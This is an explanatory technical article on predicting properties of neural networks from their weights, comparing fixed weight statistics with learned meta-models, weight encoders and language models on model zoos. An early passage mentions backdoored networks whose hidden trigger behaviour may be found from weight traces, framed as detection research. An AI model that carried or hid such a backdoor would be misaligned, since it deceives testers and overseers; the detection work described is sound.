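# Simple weight statistics as baselines for learned interpretability tools

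## Weight statistics and the learned tools they are compared with

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, most of which are called weights. The weights are stored in matrices, usually one or a few per layer. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds numbers called biases, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. The weights are then fixed, and anyone who has the network's file can read them.

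Around 2020, some researchers began to treat weights as data, though the field had long treated them only as the end product of training. They gathered trained networks with known properties into collections called model zoos, and studied what they could learn about a network from its weights alone, without running it. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, describe the weights of published models as a new data modality.

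Some of the questions are modest, such as how accurate a network is or which dataset and settings produced it. Others matter for safety, such as whether a network has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into it that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A tester who does not know the trigger may never see the behaviour by running the network, as Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt point out in *Weight Oracles* (2026). But any trace the backdoor leaves in the weights is there even when the trigger is absent from the input.

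There are two ways to answer such questions. One is to compute a weight statistic, which is a number calculated from the weights by a fixed formula, with nothing learned. The other is to train a second model to read the weights. The second model takes more compute and is itself hard to inspect, so it matters whether it does better than the formula, and on several tasks it does not.

### Statistics from a fixed formula

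The simplest statistics depend only on the values of a layer's weights, not on their positions. The mean and variance give the centre and spread of the values. Skewness measures how lopsided their distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from a few extreme values (a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3). A quantile is the value below which a given share of the weights lies, so the median is the quantile for one half. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures their overall size.

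Other statistics depend on how the matrix as a whole transforms its inputs. A two-by-two matrix maps the inputs of length 1 to an ellipse. The lengths of the ellipse's two half-axes are the matrix's singular values, written σ₁ and σ₂ from largest to smallest. Larger matrices have more singular values, and the full list is called the spectrum. The spectral norm is σ₁, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input.

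The table gives the formulas and their values for two small matrices. In the formulas, w is a single weight, n is the number of weights, μ is their mean and v is their variance.

| Statistic | Formula | [[3, 0], [0, 1]] | [[3, 1], [0, 0]] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean μ | Σw / n | 1 | 1 |
| Variance v | Σ(w − μ)² / n | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skewness | Σ(w − μ)³ / (n·v^1.5) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | Σ(w − μ)⁴ / (n·v²) | 2 | 2 |
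| Minimum, median, maximum | quantiles for 0, ½ and 1 | 0, 0.5, 3 | 0, 0.5, 3 |
| Frobenius norm | √(Σw²) = √(Σσ²) | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Singular values | σ₁, σ₂ | 3, 1 | 3.16, 0 |
| Spectral norm | σ₁ | 3 | 3.16 |
| Stable rank | Σσ² / σ₁² | 1.11 | 1 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σp·ln p), with p = σ / Σσ | 1.75 | 1 |

The two matrices have the same four entries in different positions. Every row down to the Frobenius norm has the same value for both, because none of those formulas depends on position. But the left matrix triples the first coordinate of its input and leaves the second unchanged, while the right matrix sends (x, y) to (3x + y, 0), which maps the whole plane onto a line and sends (1, −3) to (0, 0). A layer with the right matrix therefore loses a dimension, and only the spectral rows show this.

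Stable rank recurs in this field. The ordinary rank of a matrix counts its nonzero singular values, and a tiny change to one entry can alter the count. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, describe the stable rank as a continuous counterpart. It always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it is low when a few directions dominate. Their example is a matrix whose singular values halve at each step (1, ½, ¼ and so on). It has full rank, but its stable rank stays below 4/3 at any size. Effective rank is a similar measure based on entropy, which *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) pairs with the Frobenius norm to separate scale from shape. The spectral norm equals the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the stable rank. In the left-hand column, for example, 3.16 / √1.11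 gives 3. *MSign* (2026) uses this relation to explain why training can become unstable when stable rank falls.

Another spectral statistic, usually written α, comes from random matrix theory. It is the exponent of a power law fitted to the distribution of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of the singular values of W. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, list α beside norms defined from the same eigenvalues, so their "Frobenius" and "spectral" norms are the squares of the ones in the table. They also find that real spectra often fit a power law poorly, which makes α less reliable than the other statistics.

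The same statistics can be computed over a whole network at once or over each layer separately, and the choice makes a large difference to how much information they retain. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) used the mean, the variance and five quantiles. These give seven features when computed over a whole network of 4,970 weights, and 56 when computed separately for the weights and biases of each of its four layers.

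"Nothing learned" describes only the formulas for the statistics. Unterthiner and colleagues still had to fit a regression model to predict accuracy from 56 numbers, and most comparisons in this field do the same. Using statistics removes the need to learn which features of the weights to extract.

### Tools that learn to read a network

Probes, the oldest of the learned tools, use a network's activations rather than its weights. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes as it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier trained on these values to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual logic, in which researchers take the network to encode the property if the probe does better on the activations than on some simpler baseline. This section includes probes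 because, as with the other learned tools, a high score may not reflect anything the network learned.

A meta-model predicts properties of another network from that network's weights. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) built some of the first in *Classifying the classifier*. They released 320,000 weight snapshots from 16,000 networks and trained meta-models to recover each network's training setup, such as its dataset or optimiser. The meta-models could recover a great deal about the setup from a short run of consecutive weights taken from a random place in the network.

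A weight encoder compresses a network's weights into a vector, and a decoder tries to rebuild the weights from that vector, so training needs no labels. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (2024) reviews work on "hyper-representations", which adds a contrastive objective that pulls the vectors of related networks together and pushes those of unrelated networks apart. A simple predictor then estimates accuracy or other properties from the vector. Researchers hope the vector holds more information than a list of means and quantiles would.

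The newest tools are language models. Kabra and colleagues fine-tuned one with three billion parameters to take the rows of a small network's weight matrices as tokens, alongside a question in English. Others use language models without fine-tuning them. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, pasted every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters into a prompt for Claude Opus 5.5 as plain text and asked what the networks had learned to recognise. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Takehi and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra named the shape that each of three small image generators draws. A model that answers such questions correctly may have recognised a familiar setup rather than worked through the weights. Ahmed's controls, which include shuffled weights, address this possibility.

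### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

Many different sets of weights produce the same function, and the statistics and the learned tools handle this differently. The simplest example is the order of the hidden units in a layer, which is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves every output of the network unchanged. In *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023) write this for a two-layer network as a permutation of the rows of the first matrix and the matching permutation of the columns of the second.

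Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit has incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 2, and the second has (1, 0) and 5. Written out layer by layer, the weights are 3, 4, 1, 0, 2, 5. Swapping the units changes the list to 1, 0, 3, 4, 5, 2. The network still computes the same function, but a meta-model that takes the raw list as input now gets a different number in every position. The mean, variance, quantiles and singular values of each layer stay the same. A layer of sixteen units has about 21 trillion orderings, and a learned tool has to learn from examples that they are all equivalent, unless its designers build the equivalence in, as Navon and colleagues did. Layer statistics are the same for every ordering, which is probably part of why they are hard to beat.

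The most common nonlinear function, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying its input by a positive constant therefore multiplies its output by the same constant. This means one can multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant, and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant, without changing what the network computes. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) spells out this rescaling unit by unit.

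For example, a unit with incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 2 receives 3 + 4 = 7 for the input (1, 1) and passes on 7 × 2 = 14. Multiplying the incoming weights by ten and dividing the outgoing weight by ten gives (30, 40) and 0.2. The unit then receives 70 and still passes on 70 × 0.2 = 14. Its output is also unchanged for every other input, but the norm of its three weights rises from √29, about 5.4, to about 50.

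Mason-Williams and colleagues state this as a theorem. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying the whole first matrix by a positive constant b and dividing the second by b leaves the function unchanged, so a suitable b can make a layer's norm arbitrarily large or small. They conclude that norms cannot be expected to predict how good a layer is, and that averaging over the layers does not help. The claim about averaging needs some care, because averaging the logarithms of the two norms cancels b. This cancellation fails when the units have different factors, since multiplying one unit by a large constant and dividing another by it raises the norms of both layers.

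The theorem does not apply to stable rank or α, since both depend only on ratios of eigenvalues, in which b cancels. Here too, this invariance holds only when all units are scaled by the same factor. If the rows of [[3, 0], [0, 1]] are the incoming weights of two hidden units, tripling the second row and dividing that unit's outgoing weights by three leaves the network's behavior unchanged but raises the stable rank from 1.11 to 2, the maximum for a matrix of this size. Ipsen and Saibaba prove more generally that multiplying a matrix by an invertible matrix can raise its stable rank to the maximum or lower it to the minimum.

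Reordering works with any nonlinear function, but rescaling needs one whose output scales with its input, as ReLU's does. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that rescaling fails for the older sigmoid and tanh functions. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes further symmetries in the attention layers of transformers, the networks behind language models. Navon and colleagues left rescaling for later work, and the designs in *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) and *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) have since included it. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* still lists plain weight statistics among its baselines.

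Norms can take almost any value without a change in function, but they can still predict properties of the networks in a model zoo. Nobody has rescaled these networks' units at random, so the size of their weights depends on initialisation, learning rate, length of training and weight decay (a penalty that shrinks weights during training). A norm can therefore reflect how a network was trained without indicating what it computes, and it will predict a property well when that property is correlated with training history. For example, if the backdoored networks in a test set happened to train for longer than the clean ones, the norm may separate the two groups because of the extra training rather than the backdoors. Such a difference is called a confound, and a learned tool can pick it up just as easily.

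### What follows when a statistic matches a tool

Most comparisons between statistics and tools use one of two scores. One is R², which applies to predicted quantities such as accuracy. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the predictor's mean squared error to that of the best constant guess. R² is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a predictor only as good as the constant guess, and negative for a worse one.

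A detector's AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a backdoored network, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank negative cases above positive ones.

If a weight norm and an elaborate meta-model reach the same score on a task, people draw three different conclusions. The mildest is that a high score on the task requires no understanding of the network's structure. A stronger one is that the meta-model itself relies on the norm. The third is that the meta-model adds nothing to what the norm already provides.

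The norm scored well even though it contains no information about structure. At least for the networks tested, a high score on this task is therefore not evidence that a tool detects structure.

It does not follow that the tool relies on the norm, because two methods can reach the same answers in different ways. In natural language inference, for example, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. Models that never saw the premise did surprisingly well, because the people who wrote the hypotheses had carelessly left patterns in them, and many concluded that ordinary models were ignoring the premise too. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, found that their full model did use the premise, though unevenly. On a standard dataset,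 their model reached 70% accuracy without the premise and 91% with it. They then took examples that could be solved without the premise and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answer. The full model switched to the new answer at least 76% of the time for five of the six kinds of change, and 42% of the time for the sixth, from "leaves it open" to "implies". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models do rely on such patterns, depending on the task and the data, so reliance has to be measured case by case.

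Unterthiner and colleagues predicted the accuracy of small image classifiers from all 4,970 raw weights and, separately, from the 56 layer statistics. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the raw weights gave an R² of 0.970 and the statistics 0.984. The researchers also shuffled the values within each layer of the test networks, keeping weights and biases apart, which leaves all 56 statistics unchanged. The raw-weight predictor's estimates still moved by 6.7 percentage points on average, when the best of these networks reached only 56% accuracy. The predictor was therefore using the positions of the values and not just the statistics. This does not show that it used the networks' structure, since it may simply have been sensitive to certain positions in the list.

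Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reports a similar split in a neighbouring field, where language models judge whether a proposed explanation of a feature inside a network fits the words marked in a text. A rule that used only the number of marks, and not the explanation, got 96.9% right, averaged over fitting and non-fitting examples, compared with 83.8% for the language models. However, the rule required knowing how many marks the non-fitting examples carried. Chen also checked two of the language models and found that neither model's verdicts followed the number of marks.

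When a learned tool does no better than a simple baseline, the suspicion that it relies on the same information is sometimes right. Kabra and colleagues first tried to teach their language model to reproduce one block of a small transformer from its weights, but the model's accuracy stuck at 45%. A classifier given only the block's input, and not its weights, reached 45.1%, which suggested that the language model was making little use of the weights. Kabra and colleagues then traced which inputs drove the model's learning. They found that the matrices central to the block's computation received comparatively little of the training signal, which supported the suspicion.

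Whether the tool adds anything is a separate matter again, and here a comparison of scores can mislead even when the tool loses. Hewitt and colleagues give an example. Most English words nearly always belong to one part of speech, so a baseline that knows only the word does well. Imagine a representation that encodes the part of speech only for the ambiguous words. On its own it scores far below the baseline, though it holds precisely what the baseline lacks. Their remedy is to train one predictor on the baseline and the representation together, train another on the baseline alone, and subtract:

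added value = score(baseline + representation) − score(baseline)

One way to test whether a tool adds information beyond the weight norms is to fit one predictor on the norms alone and another on the norms and the tool's output, then compare them on networks that neither has seen. For ELMo, an early language model, the same method gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech in the top layer beyond the baseline, whereas subtracting the baseline's score from the layer's score gave 0.16 bits.

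A predictor's score measures how much information its method can extract from the weights, which is less than the weights contain. The raw weights hold at least as much information as the 56 statistics computed from them, yet predictors given the statistics scored higher. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest two reasons. Computing quantiles requires sorting, which their regression models presumably could not do, and a model with 56 inputs needs fewer training examples than one with 4,970.

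## Predicting an image classifier's accuracy from its weights

Two groups posted the first studies in this line of work in February 2020. Unterthiner and colleagues at Google predicted accuracy from the weights, while Eilertsen and colleagues at universities in Sweden and Germany used the weights to infer the training setup. Both groups tried simple layer statistics alongside more flexible methods, and both said they were surprised by how well the statistics worked.

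### The Small CNN Zoo

Unterthiner and colleagues trained about 30,000 small image classifiers on each of four standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers), with the last two converted to greyscale. They released the resulting 120,000 networks as the Small CNN Zoo. A CNN, or convolutional neural network, slides small filters across an image.

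Every network has the same architecture: three convolutional layers with 16 filters each, an averaging step, and a final layer that turns the 16 averages into scores for ten classes. The first convolutional layer has 160 parameters, the other two have 2,320 each, and the final layer has 170.

The networks differ in their hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes before training starts. Each network got its own random draw of these:

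- the optimiser, which was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of two methods that adapt the step size for each weight, Adam and RMSProp
- the learning rate, over a hundredfold range
- the strength of weight decay, over a millionfold range
- the dropout rate, meaning the share of units switched off at random during training
- the type and variance of the random initial weights
- the nonlinear function, ReLU or tanh
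- the share of the training images used, from a tenth to all of them

No combination occurs twice, so the test set never contains a near-copy of a network from the training set. According to the documentation that Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues released with the data, all the networks share the random seed 42, and each trained for 86 epochs, or passes through its training images. The amount of training still varied, because networks trained on only a tenth of the images received far fewer weight updates.

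### Layer statistics against raw weights

Unterthiner and colleagues compared three kinds of predictor. The first and simplest takes a weighted sum of its inputs and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The second, boosted trees, adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The third is an ordinary neural network. For each, they tried 1,000 settings, chose the best by cross-validation, and scored it on networks they had held back.

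Boosted trees did best overall. The table gives their R² for different inputs.

| Input to the boosted trees | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 statistics, layer by layer | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All 4,970 raw weights | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| 170 raw weights of the final layer | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| 28 statistics of the first and final layers | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
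| 14 statistics of the final layer | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Norms, layer by layer | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| 7 statistics of the whole network | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Hyperparameters | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |

The layer statistics predict accuracy better than the raw weights or the hyperparameters on all four datasets. Every score is close to 1, which makes the margins look small. On CIFAR-10, the scores correspond to typical errors of about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy for the statistics, 2 for the raw weights and 3 for the hyperparameters. Twenty-eight statistics from the first and final layers do as well as all the raw weights, and the norms alone do nearly as well.

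Much of the information that predicts accuracy is in the final layer. A predictor given only that layer's 170 raw weights scores almost as high as one given the full set, and the trees used the layer's parameters, especially its biases, more than any others. Shuffling values within the final layer changed the raw-weight predictor's estimates by 5.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 for shuffling within the three convolutional layers.

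Predicting accuracy well from the statistics requires a flexible predictor. A weighted sum of the 56 statistics reaches an R² of 0.920 on MNIST but only 0.727 on CIFAR-10, so the trees must be picking up thresholds or interactions that a weighted sum misses. Unterthiner and colleagues examined the trees' feature importances and fitted regressions that select a few inputs, but found no consistent simple rule behind the predictions.

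Inspecting the CIFAR-10 networks by hand showed that the range of the biases (largest minus smallest) in the first and final layers often rises with accuracy. The networks trained with Adam or RMSProp form two distinct groups, one performing well and one near chance. The largest bias in the final layer is below 0.1 in every network near chance and above 0.1 in all the others. All biases start at zero in this zoo, so a small maximum probably means that training hardly changed the final layer.

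Later learned tools have predicted accuracy better than the 56 statistics on the same model zoo. These include the tools in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023), which build in the symmetry under reordering of neurons. For the off-the-shelf predictors of 2020, though, the statistics were a better input than the raw weights.

### Other datasets and architectures

A predictor fitted to one collection of networks might only have learned patterns specific to that collection. To test this, Unterthiner and colleagues took the trees they had fitted to one dataset's networks and applied them, without refitting, to networks trained on another. Absolute predictions become less reliable in this test because most MNIST networks exceed 60% accuracy and no CIFAR-10 network does, so they measured how well the trees ranked the networks, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of network pairs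 ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than guessing.

On held-out networks from the same dataset, τ ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. Across datasets, it ranged from 0.60, for predictors trained on SVHN networks and tested on MNIST networks, to 0.80, for those trained on MNIST networks and tested on CIFAR-10 networks. A τ of 0.60 means that the predictor orders four out of five pairs of networks correctly, which is good for a method fitted without any networks from the test dataset.

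Transfer to a different architecture was weaker. The test used 216 residual networks, a much deeper design, in three widths and trained on colour CIFAR-10 images. The predictor could use only the 14 statistics of the final layer, because their number is the same for any architecture. Its predictions had a τ with test accuracy of 0.28 for the narrowest networks, 0.59 for the middle width and 0.32 for the widest. Training accuracy, where it can be measured, is a far better predictor, with τ values of 0.83, 0.77 and 0.64 for the same networks. In a separate test on plain fully connected networks, predictors transferred between layer sizes, datasets or both had τ values between 0.46 and 0.81.

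For the residual networks, the predictor's ranking agreed better with training accuracy than with test accuracy. The gap was clearest for the widest networks, where τ was 0.50 for training accuracy and 0.32 for test accuracy. The two accuracies hardly differ in the Small CNN Zoo, so a predictor fitted there cannot learn to distinguish them. It may be estimating how well a network fits its training data, which is little help in detecting overfitting.

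Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022), in *Model Zoos*, found a similar pattern in a newer collection with varied hyperparameters. Linear predictors using layer statistics explained 69% of the variance in accuracy among MNIST networks but only 14% of the variance in the gap between training and test accuracy. For small CIFAR-10 networks, the shares were 88% and 41%. The weaker prediction of the gap is a concern for using such a predictor in place of a test set, because a test set is meant to detect overfitting.

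### Hyperparameters and failed networks

In this zoo, the hyperparameters are a confound because they affect both a network's accuracy and the size of its weights. A predictor could infer the training setup from the weights and then estimate accuracy from the setup.

The last row of the table shows that boosted trees given only the hyperparameters predict accuracy with an R² between 0.918 and 0.935. No single setting accounts for this (the learning rate by itself never gets above 0.035), so the combination must matter. Most of the variance in accuracy is therefore predictable from information available before training.

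On CIFAR-10, the layer statistics predict accuracy better than the hyperparameters do, leaving 1.6% of the variance unexplained rather than 6.6%. With the seed fixed, however, the hyperparameters in principle determine the whole training run, including its accuracy, so a perfect predictor would need nothing else. Unterthiner and colleagues make this point and attribute the gap to how many examples a predictor needs with each kind of input. The outcome of a training run is easier to predict from its final weights than from its settings. This is a real advantage of the statistics, but it does not show that they capture anything beyond how the training went.

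Unterthiner and colleagues also tested whether the size of the weights affects the raw-weight predictor by multiplying every parameter of a network by the same number. Dividing by ten moved the estimates by 11 percentage points on average, while multiplying by ten moved them by less than 5. This difference probably arises because the trees only compare values with thresholds, so a value that has passed the last threshold can grow further without changing the estimate. They assume that the rescaling doesn't change a ReLU network's accuracy, but that holds only when the biases are zero, so part of the shift may reflect a real change in its accuracy.

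Failed networks can also inflate R². Suppose half the networks are stuck at 10% accuracy and the other half are scattered around 50%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A predictor that only tells the two groups apart, and assigns each network its group's average accuracy, would have an R² of 0.99. Among the Adam and RMSProp networks, the largest final-layer bias would be enough to tell the two groups apart.

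The rankings suggest that the statistics also order many networks correctly within the groups. In the imagined collection, a predictor that separated the halves correctly but ranked networks at random within each would have a τ of about 0.5, while the statistics reached 0.93 on CIFAR-10.

Unterthiner and colleagues did not exclude failed networks. The closest test of excluding them is in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024), which introduced a zoo of small transformers, rather than CNNs, trained on MNIST and on AG News, a set of news articles. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* gives the zoo's size as 62,756 MNIST networks and 63,796 AG News networks. The 2024 paper scored its predictors on all the networks and then again after dropping those below 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% accuracy. Boosted trees, one of the baselines, had a τ of 0.860 on all the MNIST networks and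 0.884 on those above 80% accuracy, compared with 0.859 and 0.872 for AG News. Separating failures from successes was clearly not the main source of those scores. It is not known whether the Small CNN Zoo would behave the same way, but its high τ makes that likely.

### Recovering the training setup

If a predictor works by inferring the hyperparameters, as suspected, it must be possible to recover them from the weights. Eilertsen and colleagues tested whether it is. They trained 13,000 convolutional networks with randomly chosen settings and architectures, and 3,000 more with a single architecture of 92,868 weights. Unlike Unterthiner and colleagues, they discarded networks whose accuracy fell below a cut-off for each dataset, ranging from 25% for CIFAR-10 to 80% for MNIST. This left about 10,500 of the 13,000.

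For whole networks, they tried to recover the dataset, the batch size, the optimiser, the nonlinear function, the type of initialisation, and whether the training images had been randomly distorted to add variety. For the simple approach, they calculated the mean, variance, skewness and five percentiles (1, 25, 50, 75 and 99) of the weights. They then calculated the same eight measures for the weights' gradient, by which they evidently mean the change from one position to the next, making 16 features in all. Only the gradient features depend on the order of the weights. Computing the 16 separately for each type of weight in each layer gives 480 features.

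A support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes, then predicted each setting from the features. It was compared with a deep meta-classifier that had 21 layers and almost 11 million weights of its own, and took the full list of 92,868 weights as input.

The deep model recovered everything except batch size with fairly high accuracy. A linear support vector machine on the 480 layer features came close, especially for the dataset, the optimiser and the nonlinear function. Eilertsen and colleagues call this their most surprising result. They plot the accuracies without listing them, and describe the linear model as "not very far" from the deep one. When they computed the features over the whole network at once, performance dropped, as it did in the Small CNN Zoo.

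The deep model clearly beat the simple statistics when the input was only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of the total on average, from a random place in a network of unknown architecture. The methods now also had to predict five features of the architecture, such as the filter size and the number of layers. Without information about which layer the weights came from, the linear classifier did poorly. A more flexible support vector machine did better but was still mostly far behind the deep model. The statistics worked best for predicting the type of initialisation, which largely determines how the starting weights are distributed.

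This part of the comparison was not quite even, because the deep model trained on freshly chosen pieces at every step for 500 epochs, while the support vector machines got ten fixed pieces from each network. The extra data may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The choice of classifier also mattered. Logistic regression on the features did no better than guessing, even though it draws a linear boundary, as the linear support vector machine does. The problem was presumably in the fitting, but a researcher who tried only logistic regression would have concluded that the statistics were useless.

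Eilertsen and colleagues also looked at which features the linear classifier weighted most. For predicting the dataset, these were extreme percentiles of the gradient of the first layer's filters, which respond to edges in the images, while for predicting the optimiser they were the statistics of the biases in the convolutional layers. The optimiser is also a strong predictor of accuracy in Unterthiner and colleagues' CIFAR-10 collection, where networks trained with SGD were markedly less accurate than those trained with Adam or RMSProp. A predictor of accuracy that relies on biases may therefore work partly by identifying the optimiser.

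The deep model did not depend on the biases in the same way. In a preliminary experiment, removing the biases and the batch normalisation parameters (batch normalisation rescales activations during training) from the model's input did not significantly change its accuracy. The ordinary weights evidently contain enough of the same information.

### Training length and the shared seed

Training length can mislead in the same way as a hyperparameter, and in many zoos the two vary together. Eilertsen and colleagues ended each run when its accuracy on held-out images stopped improving, so training length depended on the other settings. Anything that predicts the optimiser in their collection could partly be measuring how long the network trained.

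Schürholt and colleagues provide figures that separate these influences. They built two kinds of zoo, one in which the networks differ only in their random seed and one in which the hyperparameters also vary. They saved every network after each of 50 epochs, then fitted linear predictors to layer statistics, pooling networks from all stages of training.

In the MNIST zoo where only the seed varies, the statistics predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.987 and the epoch with an R² of 0.978. By the end of training, the accuracies of these networks have a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points, so nearly all the variation in the pooled set must lie between early and late snapshots. A predictor that learned only how training changes the weights could therefore score very highly. Testing whether the statistics also distinguish slightly better networks from slightly worse ones would require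 scoring the predictions on the final snapshots alone.

In the MNIST zoo with varied hyperparameters, the R² for predicting the epoch from the weight statistics falls to 0.143, while the R² for predicting accuracy is still 0.694. For SVHN, the two values are 0.111 and 0.903. The statistics therefore cannot be predicting accuracy in these zoos just by estimating the epoch, though they may well reflect the hyperparameters.

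The random seed affects predictors that use raw weights more than those that use layer statistics. Networks with the same seed and type of initialisation start from the same values, so a given position in the list of weights has a similar meaning across networks. Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, warned that a shared seed might create shortcuts of this kind, and the later benchmark is consistent with that warning. With hyperparameters varied and ten seeds reused throughout the MNIST zoo, a linear predictor on raw weights reached an R² of 0.665 for accuracy. With seeds drawn at random, its R² fell to −0.112. The layer statistics scored 0.701 with reused seeds and 0.694 with random ones.

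All the networks in the Small CNN Zoo share a single seed, which probably gave predictors that use raw weights an advantage they would lose on networks from elsewhere. The loss may affect boosted trees less than a linear model. Even so, weight statistics would likely beat raw weights by more on networks with unrelated starting points than they did in the 2020 results, where their lead was narrow.

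## Learned weight encoders compared with layer-by-layer statistics

The 2020 predictors took raw weights as a plain list, with no information about which reorderings of the hidden units leave a network's output unchanged. Newer weight encoders learn this from reordered copies of the same network, while equivariant and graph meta-models have it built into their design. Papers on both often use the layer statistics of Unterthiner and colleagues as a baseline, under the name s(W) or StatNN, so readers can check how much the newer methods improve on simple statistics.

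### How a weight encoder works

Schürholt and colleagues introduced hyper-representations in 2021. Training has four steps:

1. Split the network into tokens, each holding the weights of one neuron or filter.
2. Encode the tokens with a transformer, which compresses them into one vector with fewer entries than the network has weights.
3. Decode the vector with a second transformer, which tries to rebuild the weights. The reconstruction loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the rebuilt ones.
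4. Contrast the network with others. Make two altered copies of each network by reordering its hidden units and, half the time, setting a stretch of its weights to zero. The contrastive loss is low when the two copies get similar vectors and other networks get different ones.

For a copy i and its partner j, the contrastive loss is

loss = −ln( exp(s_ij / T) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / T) )

where s is the cosine similarity of two vectors, T is a constant, and the sum runs over every other copy in the batch, including j. Suppose T is 0.5 and the batch contains two networks, so that i has one partner and two unrelated copies. If the similarity is 0.9 with the partner and 0.1 with the other two, the loss is 0.34. If all three similarities are equal, it is 1.10. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses.

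Schürholt and colleagues found that both losses matter on a toy zoo of networks with 100 parameters each. An encoder trained only to reconstruct weights did so on unseen networks with an R² of 0.961. However, a linear predictor using its vectors predicted the networks' accuracy less well than layer statistics did, with an R² of 0.689 compared with 0.869. Adding the contrastive loss lowered the R² for reconstruction to 0.841 but raised the R² for accuracy to 0.902.

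Without the altered copies, the encoder with both losses reconstructed unseen networks with an R² of only 0.492. Reordering alone raised this to 0.729, and reordering with erasure gave the 0.841 above.

The 2021 encoder takes in a whole network at once, which limits it to small networks of one fixed size. SANE (Sequential Autoencoder for Neural Embeddings), the method from *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning*, processes a network in pieces instead. It first reorders each network's hidden units to match a reference network as closely as possible. It then splits each weight matrix into rows and cuts or pads the rows into tokens of 289 numbers (288 for large networks). Each token also comes with its position in the network and in its layer.

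The encoder trains on short runs of consecutive tokens, using the same two kinds of loss, and turns each token into a vector of 128 numbers. The average of these vectors represents the whole network. This let the researchers move from networks with a few thousand weights to ResNet-18, whose roughly 12 million weights become about 50,000 tokens.

### SANE against the statistics

The SANE paper tests its vectors on zoos of small convolutional networks trained on four image datasets, including STL-10, a set of photographs. Linear predictors estimate three properties of each network: its test accuracy, the epoch at which the snapshot was saved, and its generalisation gap (the difference between training and test accuracy). The table gives R² on held-out networks.

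| Zoo | Property | Raw weights | Statistics | SANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Accuracy | 0.965 | **0.987** | 0.978 |
| MNIST | Epoch | 0.953 | **0.974** | 0.958 |
| MNIST | Gap | 0.246 | 0.393 | **0.402** |
| SVHN | Accuracy | 0.910 | 0.985 | **0.991** |
| SVHN | Epoch | 0.833 | **0.953** | 0.930 |
| SVHN | Gap | 0.479 | 0.711 | **0.760** |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | −7.580 | **0.965** | 0.885 |
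| CIFAR-10 | Epoch | 0.636 | **0.923** | 0.771 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gap | 0.324 | **0.909** | 0.772 |
| STL-10 | Accuracy | −18.818 | **0.919** | 0.305 |
| STL-10 | Epoch | −1.926 | **0.977** | 0.344 |
| STL-10 | Gap | −0.617 | **0.858** | 0.307 |

The statistics outperform SANE in nine of the twelve comparisons. SANE does better on the generalisation gap for MNIST and SVHN and on accuracy for SVHN, by at most 0.049. It does slightly worse on the other MNIST and SVHN tasks, clearly worse on CIFAR-10 and far worse on STL-10. The paper's main text concludes that SANE matches the baselines on small networks, but its table omits the STL-10 results, which appear only in an appendix.

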